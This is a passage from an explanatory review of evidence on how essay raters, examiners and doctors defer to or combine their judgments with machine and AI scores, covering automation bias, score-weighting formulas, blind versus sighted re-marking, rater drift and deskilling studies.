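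Chen and colleagues report overall accuracy and the error rate on those four replies. From these figures, we can calculate how often people's judgments matched the AI's verdict, including when they couldn't see it.

| | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors, verdict hidden | 75% | 52% |
| Tutors, verdict shown | 79% | 66% |
| Online participants, verdict hidden | 78% | 54% |
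| Online participants, verdict shown | 87% | 76% |

Seeing the AI's verdict made both groups more likely to agree with it, and the effect was larger when the AI was wrong. On the four misleading replies, the verdict turned about 30% of the tutors' otherwise correct judgments into errors, and 47% of the online participants'. Overall accuracy still rose slightly in both groups because the AI was right four times out of five.

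The tutors also rejected good advice, getting about 21% of replies wrong when they could see a correct AI verdict, compared with 13% for the online participants. They would have been right 80% of the time if they had always copied the AI, but were right only 70% of the time when they used their own judgment alongside it.

Written explanations led tutors to follow wrong verdicts more often, without significantly improving accuracy. Tutors also took about ten seconds per reply instead of six. Highlighting the relevant words had no significant effect on deference.

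The tutors made quick yes-or-no judgments, which is very different from scoring an essay. They were 22 years old on average, so they had little experience. Chen and colleagues also made the AI's first five verdicts correct in every condition to keep participants from losing confidence in it, which probably encouraged deference. Nobody saw a verdict attributed to a person, so the experiment shows that people defer to a machine, but not whether they defer to it more than to a colleague.

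A much smaller study seems to show that distrusting the machine can cause many errors. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* (Lopes, Kubrusly and colleagues, 2026), four professors in Brazil classified exam questions by the kind of thinking they required, with help from a version of ChatGPT. The professors followed its advice 75.2% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right only 29.4% of the time.

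That second figure comes from a few dozen decisions at most, and the scoring favored the machine. The researchers built the classifier from one expert's judgments of 200 questions. They then tested the professors on 50 of those questions and used the same expert's fresh judgments as the right answers, so professors who disagreed with the AI were often disagreeing with the expert it had learned to imitate.

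### Changing the machine's verdict on the same essay

Du, Liu and Xian (2026) came close to testing independence directly in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*. They gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper with a made-up report from an AI detector, software that estimates how much of a text a machine wrote. The report put the AI content at 7% for some teachers and 87% for others. Half the teachers in each group also saw four ordinary sentences highlighted in red as needing review.

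Without highlighting, the average mark for the same paper fell from 73.3 out of 100 with the low figure to 60.6 with the high one. With highlighting, it fell from 71.9 to 51.6.

Some of the drop could be reasonable, since a teacher who believes that a student didn't write a paper may want to give less credit for originality. But ratings of logical structure fell too, from 4.5 to 3.5 on average without highlighting, and an argument is no less logical because a machine wrote it. Suspicion seems to have lowered ratings even for qualities that the report gave no information about.

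A detector's report also serves as an accusation, so these results probably overstate how much an ordinary machine score influences people. The researchers also chose extreme percentages, and only 16 of the teachers had used such a detector before. Every teacher saw a report, so the study can't show whether the low percentage raised marks, the high one lowered them, or both. It also didn't compare the detector with a human accuser.

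There is less evidence from essay scoring itself, and some of it favors showing raters the machine's scores. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) reports an experiment in which expert raters saw a language model's scores and explanations. Their QWK rose from 0.71 to 0.77, above the 0.73 that the scoring system achieved alone. The experts can't have simply copied the machine, since they outperformed it, but they may still have been influenced by it, because a blend of two imperfect scores is often more accurate than either. It is also hard to tell from an average gain how the experts handled the essays that the machine scored badly.

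Two larger trials could fill some of the gaps. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered an experiment with about 1,500 teachers. Some would see no AI grade, some an AI grade, and some an AI grade with a short explanation. The researchers planned to make some of the AI grades wrong, so comparing the groups should show how far teachers follow an AI's mistakes.

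*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a planned trial in which 3,000 teachers would mark real student work. A third would work without AI, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and a third would have an assistant that the researchers had set up to give either fair or harsh guidance. Comparing the fair and harsh versions would directly test whether harsh AI guidance leads teachers to give lower marks.

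Data collection was due to end in November 2025 for the first trial and July 2026 for the second, but neither registry entry includes results. Neither plan includes a group that sees the same grade labelled as a colleague's, so researchers would still need to repeat the Greek experiment's comparison of human and machine labels.

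## Are scores more accurate when the reader has not seen an earlier one?

A reader who has seen an earlier score is often more accurate than one who hasn't, because the earlier score contains information about the essay. Murphy found that visible marks halved the average difference between examiners, but this could happen whether the second mark moved towards the true score or away from it. Hiding the earlier score has clearer advantages when a testing programme combines the two scores or uses one to catch errors in the other.

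### How much weight does an earlier score deserve?

Suppose a scoring engine gives an essay a 5, and a rater who hadn't seen that score would give it a 3. If the engine and the rater are about equally accurate, neither score is more likely to be closer to the true one, so the best guess is 4. A rater who sees the 5 and settles on 4 has lost some independence but is probably more accurate.

In general, the best weight depends on how large the two scores' errors tend to be and on whether they go wrong together. Let s_h be the standard deviation of the rater's errors when reading blind, s_m the standard deviation of the machine's errors, and r the correlation between the two. If the final score gives weight k to the machine and 1 − k to the rater, the variance of its error is

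(1 − k)²s_h² + k²s_m² + 2k(1 − k)·r·s_h·s_m

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

k = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_m) / (s_h² + s_m² − 2r·s_h·s_m)

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of research on combining forecasts, traces the approach to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on pairs of forecasts. When the two forecasts are given the best weights, the error variance of the combination is never larger than that of the better forecast. *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (Yee, 2007) applies the same idea to company valuations, giving all the weight to a perfectly accurate estimate and none to a worthless one.

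The table shows the best weights for a rater whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

| Machine's error | Correlation of errors | Best weight on machine | Error of combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

Correlated errors make a second score less useful. In the second row, the machine's score alone would have an error of 0.40, so adding the rater's score barely reduces the error.

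When two readers are equally accurate, the second gets the most accurate score by moving halfway to the earlier mark, however correlated their errors are. The senior examiners in Vidal Rodeiro's study moved about two thirds of the way, which is too far unless the original examiners were more accurate. But moving too far adds little error. If both readers have uncorrelated errors of 0.6, moving two thirds of the way gives an error of 0.45, compared with 0.42 for moving halfway and 0.60 for a blind reading. In this case, moving any part of the way would beat the blind reading.

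This argument assumes that errors average to zero. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) lists that among the assumptions behind the Bates and Granger weights, and Yee tells analysts to remove any bias they can anticipate before combining estimates. Language models' essay scores often violate the assumption. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) tested GPT and Llama models without training them for the task. The models' scores matched human graders' scores only weakly and tended to be higher than theirs for short or underdeveloped essays.

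A bias like this matters more for some students than others. Suppose an outstanding essay deserves 75, and a machine whose scores cluster near the middle gives it 63. A lecturer who would have given 75 but moves halfway toward the machine's score gives 69, and the student misses a first-class mark. Deferring to the machine might still reduce the average error across the class.

The correlation also depends on what counts as an error. Programmes usually measure errors from the true score, which includes any habits the raters share. A blind rater's errors are then mostly personal and are unlikely to match the machine's. But if errors are measured from the score the rubric calls for, a rater and an engine that both overvalue long essays will make the same mistakes, and combining their scores will help less than the programme would estimate from its own figures.

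### Counting the same score twice

Some programmes average the human and machine scores, as in the contributory scoring proposed for the GRE. If each score has an error of 0.6 points and the errors are uncorrelated, the average has an error of 0.6/√2, or about 0.42 points.

Now suppose that the rater saw the machine's score and moved halfway towards it. The rater's score is already an equal blend of the two. Averaging it with the machine's score again gives the machine three quarters of the weight, and the error becomes

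0.6 × √(0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.47

For example, suppose an essay's true score is 4, the machine gives it 5, and the rater would give it 4 without seeing the machine's score. The average of the two independent scores is 4.5. If the rater sees the machine's score first and moves to 4.5, the average is 4.75.

The extra error comes from blending the scores twice. If the programme had reported only the sighted rater's score, the error would have been 0.42, the same as from averaging two independent scores.

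| How far the rater moves towards the machine | Error of the rater's score | Error after averaging with the machine's score |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Halfway | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Two thirds of the way | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| All the way | 0.60 | 0.60 |

So either the rater or the programme should combine the scores, but not both. The programme can choose a weight from data and apply it to every essay. Nobody can see the weight a rater uses, and Vidal Rodeiro's English results suggest that it varies from script to script. The programme usually doesn't know this weight, so it can't work back to the blind score. But a rater can ignore the machine's score for an essay that the machine has plainly misread.

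The gain from combining scores is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a 1964 experiment in which four biology teachers marked essay answers from 290 exam scripts. The average correlation between their marks was 0.64, and it rose to 0.84 when the researcher averaged the marks in pairs. The standard formula predicts only 0.78 for pairs with no teacher in common, so some of the rise may come from comparing pairs that shared a teacher.

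More recent studies have found smaller gains. Ofqual's review cites Black's analysis of 512,224 marks from real GCSE and A-level marking, in which a second marker improved reliability only slightly. It also cites Cresswell, who showed in 1983 that simply adding two examiners' marks rarely gives the most reliable total.

In 1967 Cox made a more basic objection, that multiple marking was "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". Pilliner replied that this was true only if the examiners were each highly consistent but strongly disagreed with one another. That was unusual in a team of examiners, but it could easily happen when a human rater is paired with a scoring engine, which is very consistent and may reward different things. Averaging their scores would then produce stable results that reflected a compromise between two standards.

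### Four ways to review a disputed mark

In 2015 Ofqual compared blind and sighted review directly, using 280 exam scripts whose marks candidates had challenged the year before. The scripts came from three exam units with different mixtures of short and long answers. The 32 examiners had all reviewed challenged scripts for one of these units, and they tried four procedures:

- In a sighted review, the examiner saw the original marks and comments and was supposed to change a mark only if it couldn't be justified.
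- In a review with tolerance, the examiner did the same, but the researchers then discarded small changes. They tried limits of two and three marks.
- In a single blind re-mark, one examiner marked a clean copy of the script, and the new mark replaced the original.
- In a double blind re-mark, two examiners marked clean copies separately and then discussed any differences until they agreed on a mark.

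The double blind re-mark came closest to Ofqual's estimate of the true score. It matched that estimate exactly on 28% of scripts and came within two marks on 86%, compared with 18% and 74% for the original marks. Sighted review came second, about 5 or 6 percentage points behind. The single blind re-mark did worse, performing about as well as review with tolerance.

All four procedures improved on the original marks. But schools tend to challenge results just below a grade boundary, so the original marks on these scripts may have been worse than usual.

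The poor result for the single blind re-mark doesn't show that seeing a mark improves an examiner's judgment, because a sighted review draws on two people's work, while a single blind re-mark discards the first examiner's mark. Averaging the blind mark with the original would have been a fairer test, but Ofqual doesn't report that comparison.

A lone examiner can also miss something. When Ofqual asked the examiners why pairs had disagreed, one common answer was that somebody had overlooked part of a response that deserved credit. The other examiner can point this out in a double re-mark, and the original comments may reveal it in a sighted review.

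The single blind re-mark did worst in the unit of medium and long answers, where examiners have the most room to disagree. Its mark changes there had a standard deviation of 3.9 marks, compared with 2.6 under sighted review. This result matters most here because that unit is the most like essay scoring.

More than 80% of the changes made in 2014 were within the normal marking tolerance, and Ofqual suspected that reviewers were often replacing one reasonable mark with another. It therefore tried discarding small changes, but this made the results less accurate, and a three-mark limit reduced accuracy more than a two-mark limit. In one unit, examiners had left about 20% of marks unchanged, and the three-mark limit raised the unchanged share to 87%.

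Even a small disagreement is informative. If two equally good examiners independently give a script 30 and 32, the best estimate is 31. A rule that always restores the first mark ignores the second examiner's evidence.

Ofqual estimated each script's true score by averaging all its single blind marks, so the benchmark for each blind mark included that mark. This makes blind marks look more accurate than they are. The double re-marks had the same advantage because they started from those blind marks.

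The size of the advantage depends on how many blind marks each script had, which the description of the procedure implies was between eight and twelve. With eight, the typical gap between a single blind mark and the benchmark would be about 12% smaller than if the benchmark came from different examiners. For an average of two blind marks, the gap would be about 23% smaller. The double re-mark's narrow lead over sighted review is therefore less secure than it looks. The single blind re-mark did worse than sighted review even with this advantage, which makes that result more convincing.

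The sighted and blind conditions were also not fully distinct. Examiners did the sighted reviews first, so they had already seen some of the scripts with marks on them before marking them blind, though Ofqual thought they were unlikely to remember the marks. Of the 31 examiners who described how they normally conducted sighted reviews, 12 said they marked everything again and gave the candidate the new mark, while 12 said they didn't.

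None of the 31 examiners chose the single blind re-mark as the best procedure, and 14 chose the existing sighted review. The double re-mark was nearly as popular, but the discussion alone took about six minutes per script. Ofqual did not consider the double re-mark's advantage in accuracy substantial, given the likely costs.

### When the earlier score comes from a machine

There is much less evidence on whether seeing a machine's score makes essay raters more accurate. In the 2024 experiment in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, five experienced teachers and ten trainees each scored the same 50 essays blind. They then saw the system's scores, explanations and confidence levels, and could revise their own scores.

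The five experts' agreement with the reference scores rose from a QWK of 0.71 to 0.77, but with so few experts the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The trainees' agreement rose significantly, from 0.53 to 0.66, but they deferred too little to the system and would have reached 0.73 by copying its scores.

The experts' gain is also about what averaging their scores with the system's would produce. If their blind scores correlated at 0.7 with the system's, and QWK behaves roughly like a correlation here, the average would reach about 0.78. So the result doesn't show that the experts could tell the system's good scores from its bad ones. They agreed more with each other after seeing its scores, but five people moving towards the same score would agree more even if that score were wrong.

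The experiment also favored the machine in other ways. The system was trained on other essays from the same collection, so readers who moved towards its scores probably also moved towards the habits of the teachers who set the reference scores. No group reconsidered the essays without seeing the machine's scores, so some of the improvement could have come from reconsideration alone.

The researchers called the experiment a pilot, and no direct replication seems to have appeared since. Their system used Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, so the exact figures are now mostly of historical interest. But the experts' advantage on essays where the system had low confidence may last. On these essays, the experts reached a QWK of 0.68 and the system's more detailed scoring module only 0.55. A rater should give the machine's score less weight on such essays, whereas a fixed averaging rule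 would give it the same weight on every essay.

### Too little weight, and the wrong kind

The best evidence on how professionals combine their judgment with a machine's comes from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists examine chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists.

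The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on AUC, a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best possible combination of a radiologist's judgment and the AI's prediction would reach 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

Seeing the AI's predictions didn't significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy, although it reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Seeing the clinical history improved their accuracy, reducing their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%.

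To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revised their opinions:

log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds from own reading)

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI added to their own reading. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

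Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's prediction, taken alone, should multiply the odds by eight. If that evidence is entirely new, the radiologist should raise the estimate to 67%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would raise it to only 34%. But if the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow the radiologist already noticed, it may add nothing, in which case the estimate should have stayed at 20%. The same person can therefore give a machine too little weight in general and still double-count its evidence.

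Sometimes the overlap reverses the meaning of a prediction. If a condition affects one patient in ten, an AI prediction of 30% looks like evidence for it. But a radiologist who has seen a suspicious shadow might expect a prediction of 60% if the condition were present, so 30% should be reassuring.

In the model, giving the AI too little weight can't make a decision worse, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction and doesn't go too far. Ignoring the overlap can make it worse. Consistent with this, seeing the AI's prediction helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. In the 25% of assessments where the model predicted a benefit, the radiologists ended up 0.095 closer to the specialists' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. They ended up 0.042 further away in the 23% where it predicted harm, and 0.032 further away in the remaining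 half, where it made no firm prediction. Overall, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. In their analysis of one type of lung abnormality, radiologists would handle about half the cases even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, and they would read most of those without the AI's help. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the prediction.

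*Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives similar advice for exam marking. It recommends accepting the AI's decision when it gives full credit and having people grade mainly the partly correct or ambiguous answers. The study compared the AI's scores with those of expert graders, so it supports dividing the work but doesn't show whether the graders should see the AI's score.

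The AI also seemed to help some radiologists more than others. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the same data using a wider set of diagnoses and found that accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own tended to gain more. Among radiologists of similar ability, so did those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. Knowing when you are likely to be wrong seems to be part of using advice well, although these are only associations.

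Radiologists may not keep giving AI too little weight if they use it every day. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. The fall could mean that they learned the tool was reliable or that they stopped checking it as carefully.

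### Accuracy and error detection need different things

If one rater's score will be final and won't be combined or compared with another, showing the rater a reasonably accurate machine score should improve accuracy on average. The radiologists' results show that this doesn't always happen. Blind reading is better when the programme will combine the scores itself, or when the machine has a known bias that raters can't be relied on to correct.

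Seeing the machine's score can make a rater more accurate but also make errors much harder to detect. Suppose again that the rater and the machine have uncorrelated errors of 0.6 points, and that a programme sends an essay to another reader if their scores differ by more than one point. If the errors follow a bell curve, blind scores will differ by that much on about 24% of essays. If the rater sees the machine's score and moves halfway towards it, the rater's own error falls from 0.60 to 0.42 points, but only about 2% of essays go to another reader.

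The check would still catch the machine's largest errors, but disagreements of between one and two points, which are far more common, would disappear.

Sighted scores would also make the machine look more accurate than it is, just as sighted monitoring did for assistant examiners. A programme that treated these scores as independent would conclude that the rater and the machine each had errors of 0.3 points instead of 0.6.

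Even a programme that wants its raters to defer to the machine needs some blind readings to find out how much weight to give the machine's score. The best weight depends on the size of each scorer's errors and the correlation between them. *Forecast combinations* points out that these are usually unknown and have to be estimated from data. The programme can't estimate them reliably if every rater has already seen the machine's score.

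## Do raters' standards shift over time, and does routine checking make it worse?

Raters' standards shift over time, but in large testing programmes the average shift is usually small. Individual raters shift more than the group does. It is much less certain whether routinely checking machine scores makes these shifts worse. The closest evidence, from doctors who use AI to look for growths in the bowel, is mixed.

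### Drift when no machine is involved

A rater can gradually become harsher or more generous, or start giving fewer top and bottom scores. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (2001) presents statistical methods for spotting such changes and also covers practice and fatigue.

A change in severity is fairly easy to repair, because if a rater has become half a point too harsh, the programme can add half a point to that rater's scores. Scoring too close to the middle of the scale does more damage. Once a rater gives a 3 to essays that used to get a 3, a 4 or a 5, the programme can't recover the differences by adjusting the scores. The problem is also harder to notice, since the rater's average may not change.

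*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) looked for drift within a single season of an American school test. It used 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to seeded responses, which experts had already scored. The responses were short pieces of writing, marked from 0 to 2. On the first day, raters' scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.16 points, and the gap barely changed over the following weeks, though individual raters' accuracy varied from day to day.

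Raters on evening shifts were slightly less accurate than those on day shifts. Their average gap was 0.012 points larger, equivalent to one extra one-point error in about 83 responses. This is weak evidence of fatigue, because evening shifts were shorter (3.75 hours instead of 6.5) and raters could choose when to work. The study measured time in days, so it can't show whether accuracy falls towards the end of a shift.

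Palermo, Bunch and Ridge looked for slower changes in a 2019 study of three yearly rounds of a school testing programme. According to Measurement Incorporated, the company where they worked, essay raters became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more generous on others. The combined effect of drift on students' results was less than one point, on tests with ranges of 432 to 582 points. But shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in a total, so the standards for individual traits may have moved more than this figure indicates.

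Drift can make marks more accurate. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a University of Bristol report, examined quality checks from a 2008 writing test in England's schools. On the shorter of two tasks, new markers started out 0.9 marks too harsh and experienced markers 0.4. By the fifth check, the new markers had become about half a mark more generous and the experienced ones a quarter of a mark, which brought both groups closer to the expert panel's marks. On the longer task, severity didn't change significantly.

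The markers in England knew when the programme was checking them, and knew that they could lose their jobs over poor results. In all three studies, the programmes monitored raters by comparing their scores with scores that experts had set. The results therefore describe drift under supervision. A lecturer who marks alone has no such checks and could drift further.

### Separating a harsher rater from weaker essays

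If a rater's average score falls from 3.4 on Monday to 3.0 on Thursday, the rater may have become harsher or received weaker essays. Researchers often separate these explanations with a many-facet Rasch model. Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, explains that this model extends a simpler model of test takers and questions to include other influences, such as raters.

Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, uses a version that gives each rater a separate severity for each day. For a single writing task, it can be written as

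ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = D(θⱼ − βᵣₜ − dᵣₖ)

The symbols mean the following:

- Pₖ is the probability that rater r gives student j's essay a score of k on day t, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score one point lower.
- θⱼ is the student's writing ability, with 0 as the average.
- βᵣₜ is the rater's severity on that day.
- dᵣₖ is how hard it is to get from a score of k − 1 to a score of k with this rater.
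- D is a constant, 1.7, that sets the scale.

Uto had ten raters score the same 134 essays from 1 to 5. Each rater scored a quarter of the essays each day for four days, in a different random order. Uto also recruited five people to score in deliberately odd ways, such as getting harsher every day, to test whether the model would detect this. The table shows the estimated severity of four of the fifteen raters. Higher numbers mean harsher scoring.

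| Rater | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 9 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 |
| Rater 6 | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Rater 4 | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| Rater 11 (told to get harsher) | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

By these estimates, an average writer's essay (θ = 0) would score about 0.4 points higher if it reached Rater 6 on day 3 instead of day 1. For this rater, the step from a 3 to a 4 has a difficulty of 0.46. On day 1, the log odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1.7 × (0 − 0.44 − 0.46) = −1.53, so the rater would give 22 fours for every 100 threes. On day 3, they are 1.7 × (0 + 0.02 − 0.46) = −0.75, or 47 fours for every 100 threes. Repeating this calculation for every step gives an expected score of 2.64 on day 1 and 3.07 on day 3.

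Some of the changes in the table are probably due to chance. With about 33 essays a day, the standard error of a rater's severity on one day is roughly 0.14, even if the students' abilities are known exactly, so the difference between two days has a standard error of about 0.19. The changes for Raters 4 and 6 are probably large enough to be real, but most of the other ordinary raters changed by less than 0.19.

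Uto's model reduces the effect of chance by assuming that a rater starts each day near the previous day's severity:

βᵣₜ ~ N(βᵣ,ₜ₋₁, σᵣ)

One assumption of the model is that a rater's severity today follows a bell curve centred on yesterday's. The curve's standard deviation, σᵣ, summarises how much the rater drifts. It was 0.10 for Rater 9, 0.26 for Rater 6 and 0.67 for Rater 11. The model fitted the data better with this assumption than without it.

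The model would not detect a rater's gradual shift towards middle scores, because it lets the rater's severity change from day to day but keeps the step difficulties fixed. Such a shift is hard to recognise anyway. Uto told one of the five extra raters to give mainly 2s, 3s and 4s, but four of the ten ordinary raters had an even wider gap between the difficulties of their lowest and highest steps, which means that they also tended to avoid extreme scores.

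### Re-scoring old essays

A model of this kind can't easily detect a change that all raters share. If average scores fall from one year to the next, the raters may have become harsher or the students may have written worse. Trend scoring separates the two by having this year's raters score some of last year's essays again, mixed in with the new ones and without the old scores. The essays haven't changed, so

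shift in standard = average new score − average old score

Suppose that 200 essays averaged 3.10 last year and average 2.95 when rescored this year. The standard has become 0.15 points harsher. If the changes on individual essays have a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error is 0.7/√200, or about 0.05, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The programme could retrain its raters or add 0.15 points to this year's scores. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* lists adjustments based on measured drift among the corrections that programmes can make after scoring.

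The old essays need to cover the whole range of scores. An essay that got the top score last year may have had a generous rater, so top-scoring essays tend to get lower scores the second time even if raters' standards haven't changed. A programme that re-scored only its best essays would wrongly conclude from this drop that its raters had become stricter.

Calibration tests are meant to prevent drift. TOEFL raters take one at every session, but that may be more often than necessary. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, 46 experienced raters each scored up to 630 essays. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted at least three days of scoring, and the researchers concluded that calibrating less often was unlikely to make scores less accurate.

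The mix of good and bad essays differed from what GRE raters normally see, and accuracy may have depended on the type of essay question. Three days is also too short to show how raters' standards change over months. Calibration can only hold raters to the scores attached to the calibration essays. If a programme picks new calibration essays from recent work whose scores were influenced by a machine, raters would learn the machine's standard.

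### Three ways that checking could add to drift

The studies of essay raters described so far measured ordinary human scoring, so they can't show whether checking machine scores makes drift worse. A direct test would follow two groups of raters for several months, one checking machine scores and one scoring without them. Every few weeks, both groups would score some essays without seeing machine scores.

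Those blind scores would help show what had changed. Raters whose attention had faded would miss the machine's errors when checking its scores but might still score well on their own. Raters who had lost skill would give more erratic blind scores. Raters who had adopted the machine's standard could score as consistently as before, but their blind scores would be closer to the machine's.

### Missing errors because they are rare

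In laboratory search tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Checking a good scoring engine is similar, because nearly all its scores are acceptable and the checker is looking for the few that aren't.

Some of this effect can occur without any loss of attention. Suppose that each machine score gives the checker some feeling that it is wrong, measured on a scale where correct scores average 0 and wrong scores average 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The checker overrules the machine whenever the feeling exceeds a cutoff, c. If p is the share of scores that are wrong, the cutoff that leads to the fewest mistakes overall is

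c = 2.5/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/2.5

| Share of machine scores that are wrong | Best cutoff | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 11% |
| 10% | 2.13 | 36% |
| 2% | 2.81 | 62% |

The checker is equally able to tell right scores from wrong ones in every row. When errors are rare, a slight suspicion is usually a false alarm, so ignoring it makes sense. Fading attention would make things worse by narrowing the 2.5-point difference between how right and wrong scores feel.

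The formula gives equal weight to missing an error and wrongly overruling the machine. If missing errors is worse for a programme, it should tell its checkers so, because their natural cutoff for overruling the machine may be too high. It could also add essays with deliberately wrong machine scores, so that errors are less rare.

A better engine makes fewer errors, but the people checking it may catch a smaller share of those that remain. Blind raters don't have this problem, because they score every essay from scratch and the engine's error rate doesn't affect what they see.

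Some laboratory evidence suggests that people also look less carefully when a machine helps them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two examples. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman found that people reading mammograms detected significantly less when they expected support from AI. Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved less during bowel examinations when AI was marking possible growths. Both were early experiments, and neither involved judging work on a scale.

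### Losing the skill to work unaided

Budzyń and colleagues studied whether doctors get worse at doing colonoscopies without AI after they start using it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software was on some days and off others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

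The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

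Skill loss isn't the only possible explanation. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths. He also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits.

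Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the software on, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. In an earlier trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth. Busier clinics or healthier patients could have lowered detection both with and without the software. But the doctors may also have become less careful in general, with the software making up for only part of this.

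The five female doctors account for about two thirds of the missing detections. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate among the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Unusually high rates often fall later by chance, and Budzyń and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation for the large drops at the two centres that started with the highest rates. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient didn't change.

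A Norwegian trial with a different design found no clear loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
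|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors' higher final rate isn't good evidence that they learned from the AI, because they had also gained more than a year of practice and were seeing different kinds of patients.

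The trial can't rule out a loss of the size reported in Poland. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish result.

The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the effect may be more like a habit of relaxing than a loss of skill. Even a temporary effect would matter to a scoring programme whose raters alternate between checking machine scores and scoring blind.

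A longer study in Japan, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' detection rates without AI kept improving over three years, particularly among those who were already good. However, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a commentary on that study, notes that doctors found large adenomas and cancers significantly more often without the software than with it. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could also explain this result.

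*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting losses of unaided skill are. Such losses may also be easier to detect in essay scoring. Raters on major tests, unlike lecturers who check a chatbot's marks, are regularly tested on essays with agreed scores. These tests should reveal a loss of unaided skill, as long as the machine's score is hidden.

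### Adopting the machine's standard

A rater who sees thousands of machine scores may start to regard them as normal. This differs from anchoring, where seeing the machine's score for an essay pulls the rater's judgment of that essay toward it. If the rater has adopted the machine's standard, the scores they give without seeing the machine's will change too.

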